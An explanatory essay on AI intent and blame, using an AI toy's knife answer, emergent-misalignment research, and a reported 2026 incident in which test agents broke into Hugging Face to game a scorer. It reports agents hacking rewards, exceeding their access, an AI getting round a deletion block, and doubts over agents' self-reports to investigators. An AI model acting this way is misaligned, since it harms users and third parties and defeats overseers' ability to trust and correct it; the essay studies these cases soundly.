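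The critics also think the paper overstated its results on model size, because errors became steadier or stayed the same in most comparisons. The blog post now calls the relationship between intelligence and how incoherent errors are inconsistent, which seems fair. They object to the bowl experiment as well. A small model that misses the lowest point fails for lack of ability, which reveals little about what a capable model with a bad objective would do.

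The result on longer reasoning is stronger, but the experiment doesn't establish its cause. On many questions, a short argument can plausibly reach only one or two of the possible answers, while a long argument can reach any of them. Answers from long arguments would then vary more whichever model produced them, and the questions would partly explain the result. Comparing runs on the same question controls for difficulty but not for this effect. The study is good evidence that the models of 2025 often failed haphazardly on long tasks, but much weaker evidence about whether a later model could have a bad aim.

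### Emergent misalignment

Some models give answers that sound malicious, and researchers can produce such models on purpose. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o, the model behind Kumma's knife answer, on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. The resulting model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning broadly harmful behaviour that follows training on a narrow set of bad examples.

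*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect from training on bad advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice produced slightly more of this behaviour than absurdly wrong advice.

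The effect also appeared in a reasoning model, o3-mini, when the researchers rewarded it for wrong answers without showing it any. Because a reward carries far less information than thousands of written examples, Wang and colleagues suspect that the training drew on something the model had already learned. Some of the retrained models wrote in their reasoning that they were playing another character, such as a "bad boy persona".

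To find out what had changed, the researchers looked at GPT-4o's activations, the long lists of numbers that it computes as it processes text. They used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks these lists down into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature is a direction, so researchers can push the model's activations along it or away from it, which they call steering. The procedure had four steps:

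1. Run GPT-4o on the same questions before and after the bad training, and measure how active each of about 2.1 million features is.
2. Pick out 1,000 features whose activity had risen.
3. Steer the model with each one, and keep the ten that most strongly controlled the malicious answers.
4. Read the texts that activate each of the ten most strongly, to work out what it represents.

The researchers call the most powerful of the ten features the "toxic persona" feature. In training text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Pushing ordinary GPT-4o towards it produced harmful answers in the style of a comically evil villain. Pushing the retrained models away from it made such answers rarer. Several of the other nine relate to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

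Wang and colleagues offer an explanation. While learning to predict text, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character. Bad advice about cars is more likely to come from a villain or a joker than from a competent assistant, so training on it makes the model more likely to imitate those characters, including their other habits, such as recommending bank robbery.

The misalignment was easy to reverse. The researchers retrained the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code, and its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct but unrelated health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%. But the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The health advice seems to have suppressed the broader misalignment without undoing the tendency to write insecure code that led to it. Wang and colleagues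 warn that other kinds of misbehaviour may be harder to reverse.

### The case against an evil persona

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put an instruction to be evil in front of a model's conversations, then an instruction to be kind, and took the difference between the resulting activations. They call this direction a persona vector. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), the Anthropic researchers found that training on narrow data shifts a model's persona broadly, which could account for emergent misalignment.

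Li and colleagues, at the University of Chicago, doubt that such a model has acquired an evil persona in general. They think it generalised from its training data in an ordinary way, so it behaves worst on questions that resemble the data. To test this, they used twelve combinations of six models and four bad datasets. They collected 822 prompts from real users that a malicious assistant could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before the bad training, they measured how far each prompt's activations in the model lay from the average for the training data. Then they trained the model, collected its answers, and had GPT-5.4 score each answer's "evilness" from 0 to 100.

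Answers tended to be less evil the further the prompt was from the training data. The average correlation was -0.73, where -1 would mean that evilness always fell as distance grew and 0 would mean no relationship. Models without the bad training showed almost no correlation, at -0.07. The researchers averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best-performing layer of each model, so the link is probably weaker for a single prompt. Still, someone could predict roughly where a model would misbehave before the bad training began.

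Rewriting bad advice as computer code, without changing what it recommended, cut the effect by about half on average. The researchers also found no single "evil" direction common to every model. A model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. When they removed the direction associated with its misbehaviour, the rate fell to 1.3%. When they instead removed the direction taken from a model trained on insecure code, the rate rose to 15.3%.

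Li and colleagues then compared the retrained models with ordinary ones they had instructed to be evil. If bad training made a model evil in general, the two groups should behave alike. In four models trained on insecure code, evilness fell with distance from the training data, with an average correlation of -0.75. In the instructed models the average was only -0.08, but individual results varied widely, including -0.66 for one model and +0.69 for another. In the model with the -0.66 correlation, instruction and training produced nearly the same pattern, so the comparison rules out less than the average suggests.

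People's vices also depend on the situation. An accountant may steal from clients for years and never cheat at cards, and most people would still call him dishonest. Similarly, behaving worse near its training data doesn't by itself show that a model lacks a bad character. The paper also tested questions with a few random fragments of text added to the end, which barely changed their meaning. Depending on the fragments, a model's average evilness on the same question could vary by more than 50 points out of 100. This is harder to reconcile with a bad character, since even a person who is cruel only on some occasions would hardly be so because of meaningless text.

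The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, and their findings may both be true. Wang and colleagues showed that pushing on one feature can make GPT-4o misbehave, but they also found that different bad datasets led to different mixtures of misbehaviour, none of which matched a single feature. Li and colleagues showed that, in other companies' models, the training data largely determines where the misbehaviour appears.

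### Losing the ability to stay in character

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, suggest that bad training also damages a model's ability to play any character. They had models answer a questionnaire about moral values as 100 people, including a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. The models rated each statement from 0 to 5 and answered every question ten times in each role.

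After training on insecure code, the models gave more extreme answers. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19% of its answers before the training and 73% after. Training on secure code also raised the figure, but only to 48%. The answers also became less stable when the same character faced the same question again. A measure of stability fell by 75% on average after training on insecure code and by 60% after training on secure code, so most of that loss comes with further training of any kind. When answers varied between repeats, they mostly varied by one point after training on secure code, but more often by two or more after training on insecure code.

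The models did no detectably worse on a general knowledge test, which suggests that they hadn't just become less capable overall. They also didn't resemble typical villains. When the researchers told an undamaged model to play a toxic character, its ratings for care and fairness dropped, but those ratings stayed high in the models trained on insecure code.

Costa and Vicente accept that a model may shift towards darker characters and, at the same time, become less able to keep any character intact. They point out that the toxic persona feature fits either account, since it might be active because training has selected a villain or because the model cannot maintain a consistent character. If the second account is right, some of what looks like malice is closer to stupidity. The model would have lost the ability to keep a helpful assistant distinct from a harmful one, and might produce harmful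 outputs without aiming to.

### A vice or a pattern of text

To predict the text of crime novels well, a program needs some way to represent how murderers talk. Novelists need this too, and nobody thinks worse of them for it. The toxic persona feature exists in the ordinary GPT-4o, where it presumably helps with the same task, so merely having the feature is not a vice.

A model that recommends bank robbery to a stranger with money troubles comes closer to having an evil disposition. It gives harmful answers to plain questions, which by Russell's reasoning is good evidence of such a disposition. But Russell also requires full culpability, and on most theories evil involves some attitude toward the victim. Steering experiments can show that a feature causes the model to produce certain sentences, but not that anything in the model regards the stranger with contempt.

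The label on a feature can't settle whether harmful outputs come from bad aims or from mistakes either. *Steering at the Source* (2026), which extracts its own persona vectors, defines the "evil" persona as one that harms people "out of malice and hatred" and takes satisfaction in their pain. This is close to Steiner's view of evil as pleasure in wrongdoing. But the researchers wrote the definition, and text that matches it shows only that the model can follow a description.

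Sarcasm also makes it harder to tell bad aims from mistakes. Someone who tells a friend "Sure, never see a doctor again" usually means the opposite. If a model's bad advice comes partly from its sarcasm features, it is more like a joke taken out of context than an attempt to hurt somebody, though a user who takes it literally will come to the same harm.

Costa and Vicente describe a theory from Anthropic, the persona selection model, in which a language model first learns to simulate many characters, and later training brings out one of them, the helpful Assistant. Bad training then moves the Assistant towards a darker type of character. On this view, just as Iago's malice isn't Shakespeare's, any malice would belong to the character and not to the model that simulates it.

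But Shakespeare could stop writing in a villain's voice, and his audience knew they were watching a play. A person who asks the retrained GPT-4o for financial advice may follow what the character says and lose money, and the model has no obvious way to step out of character and disown the advice. If Costa and Vicente are right, the fault also lies partly in the mechanism that produces every character, not just in one villain. In either case, engineers have to repair the model, since there is nothing else to retrain. Blame is a separate question, and Keshet and Véliz would say that neither the model nor the character can deserve it.

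None of this research gives much reason to think Kumma's knife answer came from a bad aim. FoloToy used a standard model, not one trained on bad advice, and the bear suggested that the child ask an adult. Wang and colleagues count an answer as misaligned only if it shows malicious intent or promotes something illegal or unethical, and telling someone that knives are in the kitchen does neither. OpenAI could check by measuring how active the toxic persona feature is when the model answers the question. A low reading wouldn't prove that the model had good aims, but a high one would be surprising and worth investigating.

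### Agents in search of a better score

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on cybersecurity problems when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

If that is right, "evil" is a poor description, because the motive doesn't involve wanting anyone at Hugging Face to suffer. Calder might be less sure, since his definition also covers wanting something that can't happen without harm, and breaking into a company's computers arguably harms it. But he requires the harm to be significant, and Card and Russell require far worse harm than a security breach of this kind. The agents come closer to meeting Garrard's test. If they gave the company's interests no weight at all,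 they resemble her bystander who thinks of his clothes and not of the drowning child, though much less was at stake.

"Stupid" fits even worse. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes agents that worked together for days on ways to make the scorer accept cheats. These agents pursued a high score with considerable skill, whereas Golob's stupid people undermine their own goals. The agents did defeat OpenAI's purpose for the test, which was to find out what they could do honestly, but that purpose was not their own.

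If a student breaks into an examiner's office to study the marking scheme, people call him dishonest or ruthless rather than evil or stupid, and they may admire his ingenuity even as they expel him. Kant would have recognised the fault, since the student puts his own success ahead of the rules. "Dishonest" and "ruthless" describe his conduct quite well without implying hatred or a lack of intelligence. They also suggest looking for the cause in whatever taught him that only the mark counts.

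Hägele and colleagues would class seeking a score by illegitimate means as a steady error caused by a badly chosen objective. They expected this kind of failure, known as reward hacking, to become relatively more important, and the break-in supports that expectation. It fits less well with their expectation that failures on long tasks will be scattered, because a large number of agents spent days on the same illegitimate project. However, their formula assumes independent runs, and these agents were in contact, so one agent's bad idea could spread to others. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents took part in the attack, which means about 500 did not.

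The agents wrote about sacrifice as well as ambition. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes agents that wrote of "sacrificing" themselves for the "swarm", and one that wrote "We should obey collective" before it agreed to an experiment that would make it fail individually. In people, this would be loyalty in a bad cause. In language models, it could also be a style that the agents picked up from one another and from stories about swarms in their training data.

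### Telling malfunction from intent

Early accounts of the break-in gave the agents a different motive. The Decoder, following OpenAI's first report, wrote that they had broken in to steal the test's solutions. METR's later interpretation is based on far more evidence, but that evidence also has problems.

The agents left too much text for people to read in the time available, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. According to Mother Jones, they noticed no cases in which it lied to them but weren't confident that they would have caught it. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, says the AI analysis was "very credulous" and often accepted the agents' own account of what they were doing. OpenAI had also limited the investigation to one week, although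 the agents' activity went on for two months. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined were spoofed, so anyone who infers an agent's motive from its written reasoning may be relying on a false document.

Smaller incidents raise the same difficulty. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected posts on X in which users shared records of AI systems misbehaving. They were looking for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the system's developers or users don't share. A language model rated each case from 0 to 9 and was told to treat doubtful cases as mundane errors. That is a sensible way to avoid false alarms, but it also makes the count depend on a decision about the burden of proof.

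To check the ratings, two human experts scored 52 of the posts. Their agreement was 0.70, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. That is respectable, but the experts still differed on a fair number of cases even with a written scoring guide. The best language model's agreement with the experts' joint verdict was slightly higher, at 0.77.

Two incidents from the collection show why the judgement is hard. In one, a user asked a Google coding tool to clear a cache of temporary files, but the tool misread the request and erased an entire drive, including years of photographs. In the other, an AI system recognised that its settings blocked it from deleting files and found another way to delete them. The outcomes were much the same, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues counted both as incidents related to scheming. But the first looks like a plain mistake, while the second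 looks more like intent because the system got round a block it had recognised.

Even there, the agent may not have intended to harm the user. Developers train coding agents to finish tasks, so an agent may treat a safeguard as another error to work around. In that case, it would have meant to delete the files but not to do damage.

The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents and investigate the worst of them, including what "motives" lay behind the behaviour and how training produced them. Experiments would help more than transcripts alone, because an investigator can restore the original situation and run it many times, changing one thing at a time. If an agent breaks rules only when doing so raises its score, it is probably pursuing the score. If it stops as soon as someone clarifies an ambiguous instruction, it had probably misunderstood.

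Obstacles are especially informative, because a model pursuing an aim tends to look for a way around them, whereas a mistake usually stops when it is blocked. FoloToy could add a filter that prevents Kumma from saying "drawer" or "knife block", and tell the model about it. If Kumma then changed the subject, the original answer was probably a mistake. If it described where the knives are without using either word, it may have been trying to convey the answer. Even then, it might only be trying to be helpful, as it was trained to be.

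## How does the designer's intent change the designer's guilt?

A toymaker's intent is often easier to establish than a model's, if the model has any, because companies leave emails, test records and launch plans. Suppose three toymakers sell identical bears running the same model. In each case, a five-year-old asks where the knives are, the bear names the kitchen drawer, and the child cuts a hand.

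Ada wants children to get hurt. She tried several models and chose this one because it told children where to find knives. Ben tried the same model and saw the same answers, but sold the bear anyway because fixing it would have meant missing Christmas. It never occurred to Cora to try the model with questions a small child might ask. Most people would blame Ada far more than Ben, and Ben more than Cora.

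### Four grades of fault

Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind, which lawyers call *mens rea*. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute published in 1962, divides it into four grades.

| Grade | State of mind about the injury | Toymaker |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing it is the person's conscious object | Ada |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that it is practically certain | Possibly Ben |
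| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it | Ben |
| Negligence | The person is unaware of such a risk but should be aware of it | Cora |

Recklessness and negligence both require a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave, so an ordinary lapse isn't enough. Anyone who meets the standard for one grade also meets it for the lower grades. A prosecutor who couldn't prove that Ada wanted injuries could still get her convicted of an offence that requires only recklessness, because her test records would show that she knew of the danger.

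It is harder to say whether Ben is merely reckless. Suppose he sells 100,000 bears and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a cut. The risk to any one child is tiny, but Ben should expect about ten injuries, and the chance that nobody gets hurt is about 1 in 22,000. He can be practically certain that some child will be injured, though he has no idea which one.

By that reasoning, a bicycle maker also knowingly injures children. The code's definition of recklessness covers only unjustifiable risks, but its definition of knowledge has no such limit. Recklessness therefore seems the better description of what Ben did wrong, since his fault was taking a risk without a good reason.

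Cora would be guiltier if an engineer had warned her that the model would probably answer questions about knives, and she had cancelled the test to avoid finding out. The code treats someone who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists as knowing it, unless she actually believes that it doesn't. Cora would therefore count as knowing what her bear tells children. She still wouldn't know that a child would get hurt, but she would be reckless, like Ben, rather than negligent. Volitionists, who blame people for ignorance only if they knowingly failed to look, could blame her in this case but not in the original one.

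### Harm as an aim and harm as a side effect

Ben will point out that he never wanted anyone to get hurt. The doctrine of double effect gives this some weight. Under the doctrine, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, people may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that good. Philosophers usually credit the idea to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a defender may kill an attacker if the defender aims to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs.

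The standard modern example of the doctrine of double effect is a pair of bomber pilots. One bombs civilians so that the enemy will lose heart. The other bombs a military target and foresees that the blast will kill the same number of civilians. Defenders of the doctrine think only the second pilot may be acting permissibly, because the deaths do nothing to advance his plan.

Joseph Mangan's formulation of 1949 sets four conditions for an action with a good effect and a bad one:

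- The action is good in itself, or at least indifferent.
- The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
- The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
- There is a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

Ben can argue that he meets the first three conditions. Selling a toy isn't wrong, he wants happy customers, and the injuries don't help him sell bears. But catching the Christmas season is not a serious enough reason to let children cut themselves. The political philosopher Michael Walzer adds that people who foresee a harm must accept some sacrifice or risk to reduce it, and Ben wouldn't accept even a delay. A vaccine maker who foresees a few severe reactions could meet all four conditions if she does what she can to prevent them.

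Under the doctrine of double effect, foreseeing a harm without intending it has never been a complete defence, though people often treat it as one. A doctor may not treat the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even if the patient's death would be only a side effect.

Ada fails the second condition, and she would fail it even with a better motive. Suppose she is a campaigner who thinks AI toys are dangerous and wants a few injuries to shock the government into banning them. Her goal may be good, but the injuries are her means of reaching it.

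Some philosophers deny that the toymaker's intent matters, since the child's cut is equally deep either way. One reply is that intentions affect what people do next. If the company that supplies the model fixed it, Ben would be pleased and Ada would look for a worse model. That gives parents a practical reason to fear Ada more than Ben.

People's moral views also affect what they call intentional. In the best-known experiment by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, a company chairman approves a plan because it will make money, and doesn't care how it affects the environment. Most people say he harmed the environment intentionally if the plan damages it, but deny that he helped it intentionally if the plan benefits it. So if the public says Ben hurt children "intentionally", this may partly express their disapproval of him, and may not be an independent reason to blame him more.

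### Hilbert's five layers

A real chatbot has many makers, and few of them resemble Ada. In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) tries to grade the fault of everyone who helps produce an AI system's answers. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, has given expert testimony in lawsuits over social media algorithms and AI. His article appeared in *PNAS* in October 2026.

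Hilbert starts from how machine learning works. In ordinary programming, a person writes the instructions that the computer follows, whereas in machine learning, people supply data and a goal, and the computer works out the instructions. The goal is an objective function, a formula that scores the system's performance. For a language model, the formula first rewards accurate prediction and later rewards replies that people like. Hilbert argues that because people choose the formula, an AI system's output is "a composite of layered human intents", and the system's purposes derive from theirs.

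He divides the work into five layers and compares each to a part of raising a child. The last column of the table below applies his scheme to Kumma.

| Layer | Who acts | Comparison with a child | Kumma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective function | Investors and the developer | The parents' language and values | Deciding to reward prediction and well-liked replies |
| 1. Training and alignment | The developer | Upbringing and schooling | Choosing the texts and guiding the raters |
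| 2. Deployment | The provider or deployer | School rules | Putting the model in a toy and writing its instructions |
| 3. Use | The user | Directions from a teacher, coach or friend | Asking where the knives are |
| 4. Duty of care | Users and operators | Stepping in when things go wrong | Noticing dangerous answers and stopping them |

At layers 0 and 1, the developer is responsible for what the system can do, how it tends to behave and how it is known to fail. At layer 2, the deployer is responsible for the choice of product and audience, the safeguards and the warnings. Users are responsible for their prompts, for ignoring warnings and for deliberate misuse. In his table, Hilbert assigns layer 4 to users and operators, but elsewhere in the article he also uses it for a company's duty to watch for harm after release and compensate the people harmed.

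### Loaded dice

Nobody at OpenAI chose the words about the kitchen drawer, but Hilbert argues that the company can still be to blame. He compares a model to a die. Someone who makes a die with only one face knows how it will land, while someone who makes a fair six-sided die chooses the odds but not the result of any roll. A language model is like a die with an astronomical number of sides, and its developer shaped the odds through training. In Hilbert's view, the developer is therefore to blame for the choice of odds rather than for the particular answer, and the same is true of the babysitter who tossed a coin.

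Hilbert then supposes that a die does damage whenever the same number comes up five times running. He puts the chance at 0.01% and suggests that a clear warning might be enough to shift responsibility from the maker to the person rolling. His figure is roughly right for a run of one particular number, such as five sixes, but a run of any of the six numbers would do the damage, so the chance is about 0.08%.

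The number of rolls matters more than this slip. Someone who keeps rolling will need about 1,555 rolls on average to get the first such run, and a popular toy might have that many conversations in an afternoon. A warning is also less useful when the person rolling the die is four years old. At most, it could shift responsibility to a parent, who would need to know what to watch for.

Hilbert grades each party's fault by how specific its intent was. A party that intended the particular output deserves the most blame. A party with only a general intent deserves blame according to what it knew or should have known, on the scale from purpose down to negligence.

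Specific intent and serious guilt often go together, but either can occur without the other. Ada picked a model that she expected to produce dangerous statements, but she didn't choose the sentence about the drawer. Her intent about the words is hardly more specific than Ben's, yet she is much guiltier. A writer who scripts "The knives are in the drawer" for a cooking app intends exactly those words and has done nothing wrong. The scale works better if it measures what each party intended or foresaw about the harm. Hilbert comes closer to this when he writes that liability requires only that deliberate decisions made a category of output a foreseeable risk.

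### Attribution, causation and apportionment

To turn the layers into a verdict, Hilbert asks three questions at each of them:

1. **Attribution:** Was this the party's own guided conduct, and under what description did the party intend it?
2. **Causation:** Did the party's choices cause the harm, and was the harm foreseeable?
3. **Apportionment:** What share of the responsibility does the party bear?

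Hilbert asks a different causation question at each layer. If a harmful habit emerged from training without anyone planning it, he asks whether such harm was a characteristic risk of the enterprise and whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced it. For a user, he asks whether the prompt dominated the result and whether the user bypassed reasonable safeguards. A child who asks a plain question about knives meets neither condition.

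The answer about causation would be much the same for Ada, Ben and Cora, because each put the same bear in a child's bedroom and could have put a safer one there. They differ in what they knew and wanted, which Hilbert considers mainly under attribution.

The shares should reflect the first two answers. Hilbert warns against calculating the shares by multiplying probabilities, because each layer affects the later ones. When several parties cause a harm that can't be divided between them, he would use the existing rule of joint and several liability, which lets the victim recover the full amount from any one of them.

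He admits that four practical gaps remain, and borrows remedies from other fields:

- With many suppliers, it is hard to prove who contributed what. Under American law on polluted sites, each contributor is liable and has to show it if its share was smaller.
- Victims can't see inside a model. If a system causes a foreseeable kind of harm, courts could presume that it was defective and let the company try to prove otherwise.
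- Product law concentrates on the moment of sale, while a deployer may later strip out safeguards or a new fault may appear. Hilbert would spell out who has to monitor the system after release.
- Lawsuits take years. He proposes an agency that could test risky systems and keep them off the market, much as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medicines.

The presumption of a defect would matter most to someone like Cora. She has no test records, which might help her at present, because an injured family would struggle to prove what a test would have found. If she had to show that she took adequate care, the missing records would count against her.

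### Does the chain of intent ever break?

Hilbert's boldest claim is that "the chain is never broken; it is only more or less attenuated". Even when one model trains another, he argues, the second model's goals come from people through the first. He allows one exception, a system that could replace its own objective with one not derived from any earlier human input, but he thinks no existing system can do this.

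Every chatbot is the result of a series of deliberate human choices, but so is the knife in a kitchen drawer. Somebody designed the blade, somebody forged it, and a parent bought it to cut vegetables. If a child is later cut with it, none of them intended the injury, and their deliberate choices are no reason to think that any of them is at fault.

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), which shaped most later philosophy on the subject, explains where such a chain fails. Anscombe describes a man moving his arm up and down at a pump to refill a house's water supply. Because the water is poisoned, he is also poisoning the people who live there. These are all descriptions of one action, and he may intend it under some of them and not others. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Oedipus, who with a single blow struck a man intentionally and struck his father unintentionally.

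Anscombe finds the relevant descriptions by repeatedly asking "Why?". Suppose someone asked one of FoloToy's engineers why he was connecting a bear to a language model. He might answer that he wanted it to talk with children, and, if asked why again, that parents would buy it. He would presumably never answer "to tell children where the knives are". He intentionally made a talking bear, and the bear told a tester where to find knives, but it doesn't follow that he intentionally told anyone where to find knives.

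A designer can choose an objective without intending everything that results from pursuing it. If the engineer is responsible for the harm, it is because of what he foresaw or should have foreseen. The University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe’s Intention* says that people who want to hold someone responsible need to ask whether he "knew (or should have known)" that a given description was true of what he was doing. Cora may therefore be to blame for negligence, but not for anything she intended.

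On Anscombe's view, makers also can't change what they intended by describing it more favorably. Hilbert quotes her as saying it is "nonsense to pretend that you do not intend" the means you take to your end. If a company designs a bear to flatter lonely children because flattery keeps them talking, it intends the flattery, even if its managers call the aim "engagement".

But the remark doesn't support Hilbert's point that liability can rest on a foreseeable category of harm. It comes from Anscombe's 1961 essay "War and Murder", which Patheos' *Anscombe on War and Double Effect* excerpts at length. Anscombe was attacking the claim that a pilot who obliterates a city can call the deaths accidental by "directing his intention" elsewhere. In the same passage, she called the distinction between intended and merely foreseen effects "absolutely essential to Christian ethics". She warned that if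 people were as answerable for what they foresee as for what they do, no act would be ruled out in advance. Companies may well have to answer for foreseeable harm, but that argument needs another basis, such as the duty of anyone who runs a risky business to look after the people it endangers.

Emergent misalignment shows that the causal chain from a developer's choice to a harmful output settles little about guilt by itself. A developer who trained a model on insecure code in 2023 would have had little reason to expect malicious answers to unrelated questions. By 2026 researchers had reported the effect, so a developer who did the same then would have had plenty of reason to expect it. Both made the same deliberate choice, and an unbroken chain leads from each choice to the malicious answers, but only the later developer is clearly to blame for them.

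Hilbert goes further and writes that when a system does something unexpected to reach a goal that people gave it, this "deepens" their responsibility. His example is the agents that broke into Hugging Face in pursuit of a better test score. Developers have known for years that a system rewarded for a score may cheat to get it, so it seems fair to blame them for failing to guard against cheating. But they would deserve less blame, not more, if no careful person could have predicted how the system would reach its goal.

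The exception is also odd, because deliberately building a system that could discard every human goal would be a human choice with foreseeable dangers. A laboratory that released a virus couldn't excuse itself by saying that the virus had mutated. By Hilbert's own standards, the builder's choice ought to count, even if the system later changed its objective.

Floridi and Sanders also compared machines with children but drew the opposite conclusion. Hilbert's comparison is with a parent who lets a fifteen-year-old drive the family car and may be liable for owning it, teaching badly, handing over the keys or failing to supervise. His comparison fits Kumma better, because FoloToy also decided when its bear was ready for customers.

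Other writers doubt that human intent should be so central. Williams-Jones (2026), in *When Intent Isn’t Enough*, argues that researchers' intent accounts for only a narrow part of responsibility, because many risks arise later, as other people circulate their work and put it to new uses. *The Phantom Agent* (2026) proposes that the law could treat some of an AI system's own conduct as intentional for particular purposes, without making the system a legal person. This would leave the people behind the system responsible but drop Hilbert's assumption that all the intentions in the chain are human.

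### A formula for blame

Hilbert doesn't say how to measure anyone's fault. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) treat causation, blameworthiness and intention as separate parts of moral responsibility. They use probabilities and the agent's preferences to define blameworthiness and intention precisely enough to compute.

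To find how blameworthy someone is for an outcome, compare what she did with each thing she could have done instead:

difference = probability of the outcome given what she did − probability given the alternative

If the alternative would have made the outcome likelier, the difference counts as zero. The next step allows for cost:

blame relative to the alternative = difference × (N − extra cost of the alternative) ÷ N

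If the alternative had a lower cost, the extra cost also counts as zero. N is larger than the cost of any option, and the larger it is, the less the extra cost of an alternative reduces her blame. Her degree of blameworthiness is the highest figure any alternative gives. For example, suppose Bob could have saved Tom only by dying in his place. The difference is 1, the maximum, but the cost is so great that with a suitable N Bob's blame is close to 0.

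Suppose, with invented numbers, that Cora sells 5,000 bears, each with the same 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a cut. The chance that at least one child gets hurt is then about 40%. Testing the bear and adding a filter would reduce this to 4% and cost $20,000. Not selling the bear would reduce it to zero and cost $500,000 in lost profit. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure cost by how much the agent minds it, but this example measures it in thousands of dollars and sets N at 1,000.

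| Alternative | Difference | Cost factor | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test and add a filter | 0.40 − 0.04 = 0.36 | (1,000 − 20) ÷ 1,000 = 0.98 | 0.353 |
| Don't sell the bear | 0.40 − 0 = 0.40 | (1,000 − 500) ÷ 1,000 = 0.50 | 0.200 |

Cora's degree of blameworthiness is therefore about 0.35, for failing to test. If N were 10,000, the figures would be 0.359 for failing to test and 0.380 for selling the bear at all, so she would deserve the most blame for selling it. The theory does not fix N. According to the paper, how much cost should count is somewhat subjective, and in this example it affects both which act Cora is most to blame for and how much blame she deserves.

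The result also depends on whose probabilities go into the formula. Cora thought the bear was harmless, so by her own estimate testing would have made no difference and her blame would be zero. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading the warnings about patients with heart disease. They would use the probabilities he should have had from reading them. The 40% in Cora's case is likewise the estimate she would have had after a competent test. Someone still has to decide how much testing she owed her customers, because the formula doesn't determine that.

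The calculation uses only what someone could expect beforehand, so Cora's score would be the same even if no child ever asked her bear about knives. It also leaves out what she wanted, so Ada and Ben would score 0.35 too if they had the same options, costs and probabilities. Likewise, someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people to one is fully blameworthy, in this technical sense, for the one death, even though he was trying to save the five.

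The definition of intention distinguishes Ada from Ben and Cora. Roughly, a person intends to affect an outcome if she would have no reason to act once that outcome was settled whether or not she acted. If exactly as many children would cut themselves whether or not the bear went on sale, Ada would no longer bother to sell it, assuming she makes no money from it. Ben and Cora would still sell it for the profit, but they wouldn't if they would make that profit anyway.

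This simple test fails when someone has two sufficient motives. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine Louis, who plants a bomb because he wants both Rufus and Sibella dead. He would still plant it if either were going to die anyway, in order to kill the other, so the simple test implies that he intends neither death. Under the full definition, he therefore intends every outcome in the smallest set that would remove his reason to act if they were all going to happen anyway. This definition would cover Ada if she wanted both injuries and profit.

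To intend a particular result, a person must also think it possible and prefer no other possible result to it. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives. If the patient dies, the surgeon did not intend the death, because she preferred that the patient live.

The answer can still depend on how someone describes the case. In one version of the trolley problem, the trolley stops only because it hits a man on a side track. If a mathematical model of the case treats "the trolley hits him" and "he dies" as separate items, whoever pulled the lever intended the collision but not the death; if it treats them as a single item, that person intended the death too. This is a mathematical version of Anscombe's point about descriptions. A company's lawyers would probably prefer a model that separates the harm from what the company intended.

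The formula also gives a precise version of a common excuse, that someone else would have sold the bear anyway. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider a man who poisons a victim whom another man was certain to have killed by other means. Under the formula, the poisoner's degree of blameworthiness is zero, even though he intended to kill. They find this reasonable and add that such certainty is unrealistic. Many people will still find the result hard to accept, and it suggests that intention must count for a good deal in any complete account of blame.

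This excuse helps Cora less than she might hope. If a rival were 90% likely to sell an equally dangerous bear to the same families, staying out of the market would reduce the chance of an injury only from 40% to 36%. But she could have sold them a tested bear, and the 0.36 for that alternative would not change.

### What Meta put in writing

In August 2025, Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* revealed a document in which Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, came close to stating that it was willing to let a product say something dangerous. Toymakers seldom put this in writing. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* has the full story.

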